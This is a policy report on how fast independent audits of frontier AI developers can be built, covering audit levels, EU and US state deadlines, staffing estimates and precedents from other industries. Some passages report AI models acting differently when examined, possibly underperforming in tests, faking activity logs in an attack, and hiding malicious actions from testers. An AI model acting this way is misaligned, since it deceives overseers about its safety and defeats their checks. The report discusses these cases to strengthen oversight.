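Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They call the costs very uncertain, and the dates for levels 2 to 4 depend on investment. Some of their co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work if developers adopted the proposal. This is a reason to check the cost estimates, though it hardly weakens the distinction between the levels.

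Large developers could afford all of this. The American state laws treat companies as large starting at about $500 million in revenue, and even a $5 million audit would cost a company of that size about 1% of its revenue. Public bodies would find it harder, since CAISI's entire annual budget would pay for about ten audits at level 2.

Illinois's compulsory audit clearly meets only part of level 2. Auditors get the unredacted documents but have no explicit right to the interviews and model access that level 2 also requires. The AI Office has the legal powers for a level 2 audit and could probably go further, but a thorough review of even one company would occupy much of its safety unit for months.

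### Has anyone got beyond level 1 since January?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the best current practice. They thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year if the industry invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets during audits. Standard methods still appear to be lacking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September that no standard existed for a rigorous audit, and in October the AI Office still described its criteria for evaluators as provisional.

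Some individual checks have gone partly beyond level 1. For example, METR and Redwood Research found the faked activity logs in the Hugging Face case, which an outside test of a finished product would not have revealed. But their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the company's decisions about them, as a level 2 audit would have had to do.

The British institute's tests also have features of both levels. According to Eastern Eye, the institute's researchers remove many of the restrictions found in public versions of a model to help estimate the worst it could do. They learn a lot about the model this way, but much less about how the company uses it.

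Levels 3 and 4 were still research projects when Brundage and colleagues wrote. Some of the tools exist on a small scale. For example, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried software from the non-profit OpenMined that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing the company's secrets and without the company seeing the tests. They have used it only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Applying such tools to a whole company is a different task, and Illinois will require its first audits in 2028 even if nobody has done this by then.

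### An accurate test of the wrong thing

A test can give a correct result and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which this happens:

- An auditor examines the best-known model while a riskier one operates elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes the system after the test, for instance by giving the model access to a new tool.
- Each part is safe alone but not in combination, as when a user collects harmless-looking answers from separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful.
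- The company protects its public product well but leaves the model's files poorly guarded, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

The Hugging Face attack illustrates the first error, since an internal model led most of it. An auditor who had spent June testing OpenAI's public products might have written an accurate and reassuring report that didn't cover the model about to lead the attack. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have also stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers, so the last error is a practical concern too.

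Auditors can reduce these errors by examining the whole company and repeating their checks after major changes. This requires more people and more access, but no scientific breakthrough. Auditors have a less clear solution for a model that changes its behaviour when it is being examined.

### Models that notice who is asking

In August 2026, Transluce reported an experiment in which its researchers gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically when the user appeared to work for an AI company.

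Small effects can matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model refuses 98 of every 100 dangerous requests when they appear to come from the developer's employees, and 96 when they appear to come from ordinary users. The difference is only two points, but ordinary users get twice as many dangerous answers as the developer would expect from its tests. This error is especially harmful because it leads the people responsible for judging the model's safety to overestimate it.

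This does not prove that the models intend to deceive anyone, because they might have learned to write more carefully for specialists, as people do. But the reason for the difference matters less than its size to an auditor trying to predict how a model will treat the public.

Researchers used to be able to partly solve this problem by reading the model's reasoning. Older models sometimes wrote that they recognised the kind of person they were dealing with. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that in newer models "that's actually no longer visible", and that researchers do not really know how to solve the problem. OpenAI has also found that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor. This matters outside tests too, because companies also read models' reasoning to catch bad behaviour during ordinary use.

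Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors must find ways to observe a model without the model detecting it. They could do this by sampling records of its real work. Steinhardt objects that random samples do not let anyone anticipate new problems. Sampling can show how often a familiar failure occurs in practice, but it would reveal the first successful bioweapon request too late. Auditors therefore still need artificial tests for rare and severe dangers, despite the tests' faults.

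### Tests that the best models have outgrown

Some tests have also become too easy. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it said that its current tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours.

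This makes it harder to enforce a safety threshold. If a developer promises extra precautions for models that can work alone for 40 hours, a test that stops being reliable at 16 hours cannot show whether a model has reached the threshold. The evaluator knows the model's minimum capability, but needs to know that the model is no more capable than the safeguards can handle. METR can write longer tasks, but skilled people must design each one and establish how long humans take to do it, and the models keep improving in the meantime.

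Tests are therefore better at revealing danger than at proving safety. If a model breaks into a well-protected system during a test, the testers know it has that ability. A failed attempt doesn't rule the ability out, because the testers may have used poor prompts or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

Testing can still reveal bad behavior. According to Eastern Eye, the British institute recently watched Anthropic's Mythos try to install malicious software, invent identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrite files to hide the evidence, all without specific instructions to do so. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. Mythos, at least, does not yet hide all its bad behavior from testers. But a law that treats a clean test result as proof of safety would rely on the weakest kind of evidence that testers produce.

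### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, so that others could confirm that companies were slowing down. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

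This could help with several of the problems above. An evaluator in the building every week can notice a new internal model, ask why a test disappeared from the release checklist, and see how models behave in daily work. Chiodo considers such contact essential. He told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

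However, to confirm that a company has slowed down, Amodei's evaluators would have to rule out large training runs that nobody has told them about, which is unusually difficult. That is a level 3 claim, and it requires a reliable account of how the company uses all its computing power. With only desks and entry badges, they would reach something like a thorough level 2.

Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, also fear that embedded evaluators would lose their independence. Chiodo imagines them going to staff drinks on Fridays and finding it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Even an honest evaluator who spends a year among people who consider a risk acceptable may come to accept it too.

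The best reply is that keeping auditors at a distance has a drawback too, since an auditor who visits twice a year sees mostly what the company has prepared. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditors in general that would also suit embedded evaluators. They would require waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry, make auditors disclose their financial ties, and look for ways to pay auditors that do not depend on the company. At the higher levels they would add more teams, so that one friendly evaluator could not decide the outcome. A company could also rotate its evaluators every year or two, though some of what they had learned would be lost. These measures would not remove the social pressure, but they would make it easier to spot and replace an evaluator who had come to side with the company.

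Another dispute is over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei answers that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects political and commercial considerations to decide what gets removed.

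Evaluators should not publish everything, because a report that explains exactly how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, and every developer has some legitimate secrets. If Chiodo's objection means that they should, it goes too far. Edwards has the stronger point, because developers can call almost any embarrassing fact about a model's training proprietary, and readers cannot judge whether a deletion is justified if they cannot see it.

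One solution, which Brundage and colleagues suggest, is to give unredacted reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Their level 3 also includes an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself. Europe might not need a new law for this. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require any additional information it needs to establish whether a developer complies, as Mondaq explains, so the AI Office could probably ask for an embedded evaluator's unredacted report. An American state attorney general might have to open an investigation first.

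## How long will it take to build up auditors and regulators?

Illinois will probably get the first compulsory audit reports on frontier developers in the second half of 2028 or in 2029. Routine checks of every large developer, both on a schedule and after major changes, seem unlikely before about 2030 in either Europe or the United States. Nobody has written the necessary standards yet, and legislators have not granted the necessary rights of access. These are bigger obstacles than a shortage of people, since a few dozen full-time auditors could probably cover the leading companies.

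| Date | European Union | American states |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | |
| July 2026 | Omnibus postpones the high-risk duties | Illinois enacts SB 315 |
| August 2026 | Commission can fine model providers | |
| September 2026 | | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405, and its governor orders a faster start |
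| 1 May 2027 | | California's criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) due |
| 1 December 2027 | | California's register of auditors due |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses such as hiring and credit | |
| 1 January 2028 | | Illinois's audit duty begins |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for products such as medical devices | |
| 1 January 2029 | | California bars unregistered auditors |

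### Europe took five years to get the power to fine

The Commission could first fine a model provider five years and three months after it proposed the AI Act. Negotiating the law took more than three of those years. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, so the work on those rules took less time than the full period.

The Act's rules for "high-risk" AI have fared worse. They cover AI used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring, lending and policing, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The duties for sensitive uses, due in August 2026, were postponed by 16 months, and those for products by a year. According to Legal 500, the recitals of the law that postponed them give two reasons: the harmonised standards, which set out in technical detail how companies can comply, were late, and so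 were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

Few of these systems are frontier models, but the same two shortages could delay frontier audits. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule partly because they needed less preparation. One office in Brussels enforces them, and a voluntary code replaced formal standards. The high-risk rules needed standards for very different products and a working authority in each of 27 countries. Overseeing about a dozen frontier developers is much simpler to organise.

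A date is also easier to keep when little has to happen on it. The AI Office sent its first requests for information almost 13 months after the model duties began, and had used none of its stronger powers by early December 2026.

Some effects of the postponement will last beyond the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to private employers for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

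Legislators fixed the new dates instead of tying them to the publication of standards, which gives companies some certainty. But if the standards are late again, either companies will have to comply without them or legislators will have to postpone the duties a second time. As of 20 November 2026, four months after its consultation closed, the Commission had not adopted its final guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

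### The American states have moved faster, mostly on paper

According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns. The audits would have started two years later than those in Illinois.

The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, that in his words moved California's oversight of AI auditors up "by a full year". The time saved varies by deadline. SB 813 had given the state until 1 January 2028 to certify IVOs, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The state must now publish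 its criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier, but it will still have to receive and judge applications after that.

The new deadline for the register of auditors is probably 1 December 2027. Mondaq gives both that date and 1 May 2027, but Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* also gives the December date. The order did not change the January 2029 date for compulsory registration.

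Officials and outside experts also had until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, and they met the deadline. They proposed that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would turn these standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

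None of this binds developers until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for it to take effect immediately. AVERI, the auditing non-profit where Miles Brundage works, has urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Either could save several months. The new law would probably still delay its requirements to give companies and auditors time to prepare, as Illinois's law did.

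So in early December 2026, California has two statutes and a detailed set of recommendations, but no criteria, register or certified verifier. SB 813 doesn't take effect until 1 January, according to its author, Senator Jerry McNerney. Meanwhile, evaluators have started writing their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. This should make evaluations more trustworthy, but an auditor also needs to know how safe a model has to be.

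### What takes the time, and what money can buy

Frontier audits still lack detailed standards, and writing them is the part of this work that money speeds up least. If a standard requires "adequate monitoring", for example, somebody has to decide how many missed attacks are acceptable, which is partly a political choice. Somebody also has to show that the chosen test predicts real harm.

The staff who write standards are comparatively cheap. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate of $7.5 million to $15 million a year for a board that an earlier version of a Californian bill on children's chatbots would have created. A larger budget would pay for more experiments but would not settle the political argument.

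Formal standards also go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues suggest pairing lasting goals with test methods that auditors revise often. California's experts propose a similar division of work between the state and its licensed verifiers, which could save a lot of time.

Higher pay helps more with hiring, up to a point. An audit of a general-purpose model may need experts in cybersecurity, privacy, mental health and physical safety, as well as people who can examine the incentives inside a company, according to guidelines described in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Many of the people who know frontier models best own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone from leading an audit of a company while holding its shares, but many of these companies are still private,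 so former employees can't easily sell at short notice. Brundage and colleagues see academia as the most promising source of new auditors, because graduate students and professors already have many of the technical skills. These recruits would still need training, and probably a year or two of supervised work, before they could lead an audit.

Auditors can get legal access only if the developer agrees to it or a legislature requires it. A legislature could require it in one short bill. Auditors may also need legal protection. A developer could sue over an honest report that hurt its share price, and a small audit firm that fears such a lawsuit may decline to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as someone is still liable for any harm.

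Secure facilities are the easiest thing to buy, since a locked room at the developer's office is enough for reading confidential documents. Software that hides the developer's secrets from the auditor, and the auditor's from the developer, has so far worked only on small models. Money can speed up that research, but nobody can say when it will work on larger ones.

Somebody has to certify the first auditors before there is much experience to judge them by. Brundage and colleagues propose letting people without a certificate do limited technical work, so that they learn on real audits. SB 813 should also save time, since California must let IVOs reuse work done for substantially similar requirements. Mondaq mentions audits under ISO 42001, but this is a general standard for managing AI and probably leaves a large gap on risks such as biological weapons. The state can pay for courses and examiners,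 but it will take at least one or two rounds of audits to learn which auditors are good.

Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that would have government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions. Funders can pay for repeat audits once there are audits to repeat. In California, an IVO's first annual report to the state is due no sooner than 12 months after the state designates it. Even an IVO designated on the day the criteria are due would not have to report before May 2028.

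### A staffing example

Auditing ten developers would take 45 full-time auditors if each developer needed an annual audit of 30 person-months (one person's work for 30 months, or ten people's for three) and four release reviews a year of six person-months each. All of these inputs are assumptions. Each developer would need 30 + 4 × 6 = 54 person-months of work a year, so all ten would need 540, and each auditor provides 12.

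| Assumption changed | Person-months a year | Full-time auditors |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 540 | 45 |
| Each auditor spends two months a year on leave and training | 540 | 54 |
| 20 developers instead of ten | 1,080 | 90 |
| Eight release reviews each instead of four | 780 | 65 |
| Annual audit takes ten people all year | 1,440 | 120 |
| 20 developers, eight reviews and the larger audit | 3,360 | 280 |
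| AI tools halve the work | 270 | 23 |

The assumption that an annual audit takes 30 person-months roughly fits the published cost of a level 2 audit, which is $1 million or more. At $1 million, each person-month would cost about $33,000, which is plausible for a senior specialist with overheads. At that rate, all 540 person-months would cost $18 million a year, or $1.8 million per developer.

Headcount therefore doesn't look like the tightest limit. Britain's AI Security Institute alone has more than twice as many technical staff as the starting case requires. Even 280 auditors would be a small profession, although finding that many specialists within a year or two would be hard.

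The right mix of skills is harder to find. Suppose a tenth of the work at each developer, or 5.4 person-months a year, requires someone who understands both biological weapons and AI models. Ten developers would need 4.5 such people. If only three were available, they could supply 36 person-months a year, enough for six developers, even if the firms hired more auditors without that expertise.

Busy periods make the problem worse. If a release review takes six people one month, the average of 3.3 reviews a month occupies 20 of the 45 auditors. Seven reviews in one month would occupy 42, leaving three for all the annual audits. Regulators would have to accept late reviews, delay some releases or pay for auditors who are idle in quiet months.

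Even a large, skilled team of auditors can't test an internal model that the developer doesn't show them. For the next few years, legislators would probably gain more from strengthening auditors' access rights than from paying for another 45 people.

### Ten clients are too few for an independent profession

Auditors would also depend on a small number of developers for their fees. Independence rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier auditors could stay below such a limit. A firm that did no other work and audited all ten developers for equal fees would earn 10% of its income from each, and one that audited only three would earn a third from each. These firms would need a lot of other work, or somebody other than the developers would have to choose and pay them.

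Rif Saurous of METR told a California senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI auditing to bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

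California's experts suggested that the state consider choosing which auditor does each evaluation. This could remove much of the pressure on auditors to please developers, because a developer could no longer replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one. The change would be much easier to introduce before the auditing industry grows and its firms come to depend on particular clients.

### How fast can the field grow?

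Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how fast frontier AI auditing can grow, and even its current capacity is uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend public reports on audit capacity and its growth rate at least every quarter, so that legislators can set realistic deadlines.

How long it takes to build up auditors depends heavily on the growth rate. If there were 15 suitable auditors today, reaching 45 would take about 1.6 years with the field doubling each year, 2.7 years at 50% annual growth, and 4.9 years at 25%. The 15 is invented, and the actual number could be much smaller under a stricter definition of "suitable".

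A legal duty to hire auditors would create demand and attract people to the field, but it could lower the quality of the work. Brundage and colleagues warn that some auditors will cut corners if demand exceeds the supply of good ones. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who helped write the guidelines on auditors' skills, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they seek an assessment only to satisfy the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing just for show. Both may be right, because minimal work is harder to get away with under a law that specifies access and evidence than under one that demands only a certificate.

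### Could AI tools do the auditing?

AI tools already do some of this work. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web. A small team could hardly have read the records of about 1,200 agents without such help. But OpenAI provided the credits free, and public funding would make auditors less dependent on gifts from the companies they investigate. The model METR used also came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so it might share that model's blind spots or even conceal what it did. Auditors could reduce this risk by also using a rival company's model. CalCompute, a public computing cluster, might help with computing costs, and California's experts want to fund it partly through a surcharge on audit fees.

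O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to make compliance much cheaper for developers too. They think future systems will run evaluations, compile reports, watch for incidents and draft disclosures. They propose "automatability triggers", which would delay a legal duty until AI tools can do most of the compliance work. Small companies would benefit most, because large ones can already afford compliance staff.

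This idea is reasonable for paperwork but risky for severe dangers. Progress that makes compliance cheap can also make models more dangerous, so the duty might begin only after the model it was meant to cover already exists. Developers would also have an incentive to argue that the tools weren't ready. A fixed date with a short list of exceptions seems safer for the most capable models.

O'Keefe and Frazier recognise that regulators need automation too. If only developers had it, the 38 people in the AI Office's safety unit could be overwhelmed by machine-written reports. If AI tools halved the work, the starting case would need 23 auditors instead of 45, but the tools would not give anyone a right of entry or decide how much risk is acceptable. AI will therefore probably shorten each audit by more than it shortens the wait for routine audits.

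### A rough timetable

The next table applies the four intervals from the start of the report. The dates up to January 2028 come from the laws, and the later ones are estimates. The California column assumes that the legislature passes a mandatory audit law in 2027.

| Interval | EU | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law to first duty | 12 months, completed in August 2025 | 18 months for audits, ending in January 2028 | One to two years, ending in 2028 or 2029 |
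| First duty to first check | Information requests after 13 months; a thorough check perhaps in 2028 | Six to 18 months, ending between mid-2028 and mid-2029 | Six to 18 months, ending in 2029 or 2030 |
| First check to routine checks | Two to four years, ending between 2030 and 2032 | Yearly audits from 2029; reviews after major changes only if the law changes | Two to three years, ending between 2031 and 2033 |
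| Routine checks to a measured effect on harm | At least three more years | At least three more years | At least three more years |

The estimate for routine checks allows about a year to learn from the first audits and revise the standards, and one to three years to train people and replace auditors who do poor work. These periods can partly overlap. The EU might need longer than the time given in the table if its 2027 budget doesn't pay for the planned staff.

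Voluntary audits could bring the dates forward by a year or more. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commissioned thorough audits in 2027 and let the auditors publish their methods, Illinois would have something to build on in 2028. Congress could speed up the timetable or delay it. The Frontier Act, a federal bill with some support in both parties, would set national testing requirements. It could give auditors access nationwide, but if it also replaced the state laws before a federal regulator was ready, companies could go another year or two without compulsory checks.

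## How long did other industries take?

Five older systems of inspection and audit took between 24 and 69 years to get from the first law to something close to the modern arrangement. These figures are less discouraging for AI than they look, because legislators left known weaknesses alone for most of that time, then usually acted within months or a few years of a disaster or scandal. The table splits each case into the four intervals introduced at the start of the report.

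| Case | Law to first duty | First duty to first outside check | First check to routine checks | Routine checks to a measured effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines, from 1906 | 6 months | 31 years | At once for safety; 24 years for effectiveness | No clean measure |
| US company accounts, from 1933 | About 2 months | Almost at once | About 2 years for company audits; 70 years for inspections of auditors | No clean measure |
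| US civil aviation, from 1926 | About 7 months | A few months | A few years; 32 years for one independent agency | Flying became safer, for many reasons |
| Nuclear safeguards, from 1957 | 2 years | 3 years | 10 years for declared material; 35 years for wider access | No agreed measure |
| North Sea oil, from 1992 | 6 months | Under 2 years | Under 2½ years | A modelled estimate in 1995 |

The North Sea looks quick partly because its row in the table starts with the rules that followed a disaster. Britain passed its first offshore safety law in 1971, and it took another 24 years before every installation needed an approved safety case.

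### Medicines

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned mislabelled and adulterated drugs, but it did not require sellers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) explains that officials had to prove a label was false before they could remove a product. The Supreme Court then ruled that the law did not cover false claims about whether a medicine worked. Congress banned such claims in 1912, but the government had to prove that the seller intended to defraud people. When officials prosecuted a former shirt salesman who sold a weed extract for diabetes, the jury found in his favour even after seeing his customers' death certificates.

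Senators had a stronger bill in 1933, but it stalled until 107 people died in 1937 from Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The manufacturer had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a word reserved for drugs containing ethanol, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. From 1938, companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe before selling it, but if the FDA didn't object by its deadline, the company could start selling the drug.

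Congress ended this automatic approval in October 1962 and also required proof that a drug worked. The public wanted stronger laws because of thalidomide, a sleeping pill associated with thousands of malformed babies in Western Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market. Thalidomide is the best evidence here that the checks prevented harm, since it did far more damage where regulators let companies sell it. But it is only one drug, and Meadows was writing in the FDA's own magazine.

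Thalidomide was also an odd reason to require proof that drugs were effective, because the existing safety review had worked. Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on the poor science behind drug companies' claims, so when thalidomide drew public attention, Congress knew it wanted to fix that problem.

Regulators then had to deal with drugs already on the market. In 1966 the FDA commissioned a review of 4,000 medicines it had approved between 1938 and 1962 based only on their safety. Hiring enough staff took even longer. The government's drug laboratory started with one man in 1903, and reviews were still notoriously slow in 1992, when Congress made companies pay fees that funded a 60% increase in review staff.

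### Company accounts

American companies that sell shares to the public have needed independent audits since the Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the stock market crash of 1929. A 1934 law created the Securities and Exchange Commission and led to regular audited reports from listed companies. The audits could begin almost at once because the country already had accountants and accounting methods.

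These laws did not set up routine inspections of auditors. The Commission could punish an auditor after a failure, but the profession mostly supervised itself. From the late 1970s, audit firms reviewed one another's work. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning large consulting fees from it. In July 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

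It is hard to tell how much fraud the new board has prevented, because nobody can count hidden frauds and better inspections may expose more of them. Still, financial auditing is probably the closest precedent for Illinois's AI law. Companies paid for their own compulsory audits for almost 70 years before anyone outside the profession routinely checked the quality of the auditors' work.

### Civil aviation

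Aviation had a strong first law, partly because the industry asked for it. Industry leaders believed that aeroplanes needed federal safety standards to reach their commercial potential, according to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and enforcing traffic rules.

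However, the Department of Commerce also had to promote air travel. People began to doubt its oversight after a crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne in 1931 and another killed a senator four years later. As the FAA recounts, Congress created an independent authority in 1938, with a separate board to investigate accidents. Two years later, President Roosevelt partly reversed this by returning safety enforcement to the department and putting a single body in charge of both writing safety rules and investigating accidents.

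On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, but the authorities had done little about the risk of collisions. Two more collisions, between civil and military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. A senator introduced a bill for a single independent agency on 21 May, the president signed it on 23 August, and the agency opened on 31 December. Accident investigation moved to a new safety board in 1967.

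Airline travel is far safer now than in the 1950s. But radar, jet engines and navigation have also improved since then, so we cannot tell from the trend how much the agency contributed.

### Nuclear safeguards

When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, it had the authority to set up inspections but no procedures for carrying them out. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes how the agency developed them. The IAEA wrote its first rules in 1959 for one research reactor in Japan, approved a general system in January 1961, and began to apply it in 1962 in Japan, Finland, the Congo and the United States. The early inspections covered only particular reactors and materials.

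The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970, required countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Nearly 50 countries worked out the details in 82 meetings over nine months, and the International Atomic Energy Agency published the model agreement in June 1972.

These "comprehensive" safeguards still had a large gap. Inspectors checked whether a country's accounts of its nuclear material were correct, but they had no procedure for finding a secret programme with no obvious links to declared sites. The system's designers knew this. They thought inspectors could not detect such a programme, and that no country would let international inspectors roam around looking for one.

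After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, people began to ask whether inspectors would have noticed in time if Iraq had misused it (*INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997)). Ten years later, after the Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had a secret weapons programme. Some of the work had been done in buildings next to ones the inspectors visited.

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to places beyond the declared sites. Each country had to accept it separately. The board had approved 46 such agreements by December 1999, according to the agency, and Carlson and his co-authors counted 136 in force in May 2020.

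Nuclear inspectors got better at detecting violations. In the early 1990s they found signs that North Korea had produced plutonium without declaring it. North Korea refused them further access and later built nuclear weapons. Inspectors also kept relying on outsiders. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The inspections may well have deterred other countries, but nobody can say how many.

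### North Sea oil

The Piper Alpha platform exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Earlier British rules had not required operators to show that they had the major hazards of a whole installation under control. In 1990, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended requiring them to do this in a safety case, and the government accepted all his recommendations (Hansard (1996)).

The government made the regulations requiring safety cases in 1992, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, assessed the safety cases. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that the regulations took effect on 31 May 1993 and that operators had until 30 November 1995 to get their safety cases accepted. The full process therefore took more than seven years from the disaster. The government moved much faster on a narrower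 problem, issuing rules on emergency pipeline valves in 1989.

HSE could reject a safety case, a power that no American state has over an AI developer's framework. By March 1995, its assessors had sent operators 13 notes about problems that would block acceptance and 575 about problems that might. Operators responded by installing new equipment, analysing hazards more rigorously and protecting escape routes better against fire.

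HSE also produced the only numerical estimate of reduced harm in these five cases. It compared the estimated risk before and after the planned improvements in 13 safety cases that contained enough data. The expected number of deaths across the 13 installations fell about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19.

This is a forecast from the operators' own risk models, and HSE was evaluating its own regulations. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement, while the other ten installations together accounted for a reduction of only about 0.5 deaths a year. HSE also accepted that other laws, commercial pressures and the shock of Piper Alpha had probably contributed. In a separate survey, nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, while most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, a more critical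 study, called the regulations a major step in the right direction but found that they still left gaps.

HSE estimated that the industry would have spent £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on complying by the end of 1995. HSE had planned to wait until late 1997 or 1998 for a full evaluation, nearly a decade after the disaster, but the commission that oversaw HSE was disappointed by the delay and asked for earlier results.

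### Most of the time went on waiting

Legislators and negotiators moved much faster after a shock than the total times suggest.

| Shock | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide reports in the US press, July 1962 | Proof that drugs work, October 1962 | 3 months |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, autumn 1937 | Safety review of drugs, June 1938 | About 8 months |
| Collapse of Enron, December 2001 | Oversight of auditors, July 2002 | About 8 months |
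| Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | 26 months |
| Piper Alpha, July 1988 | Safety case regulations, November 1992 | 52 months |
| Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | Model Additional Protocol, May 1997 | About 6 years |

Barrell (1992), then head of Britain's offshore safety regulator, wrote in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that it often takes a major accident to focus attention on weak regulation. In several of these cases, people had already identified the weakness. The stronger drug bill was about four years old when the elixir killed people, and the doubts about nuclear inspections in Iraq had been public for a decade.

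The long totals are therefore poor estimates of how long it takes to build a system of checks, since they mostly measure how long politicians tolerated not having one. The North Sea is a better guide because the government had already decided to act. After Cullen's reforms began in 1990, regulators took about five years to write the rules, assess every installation and make approval compulsory.

Waiting for a disaster also affects what the new law covers. Drilling company managers complained to HSE's researchers that the safety case rules had been written in response to a fire on a large production platform and had little relevance to their own rigs. An AI law written after a cyberattack could similarly neglect biological weapons.

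### Do the most dangerous weapons get the strictest checks?

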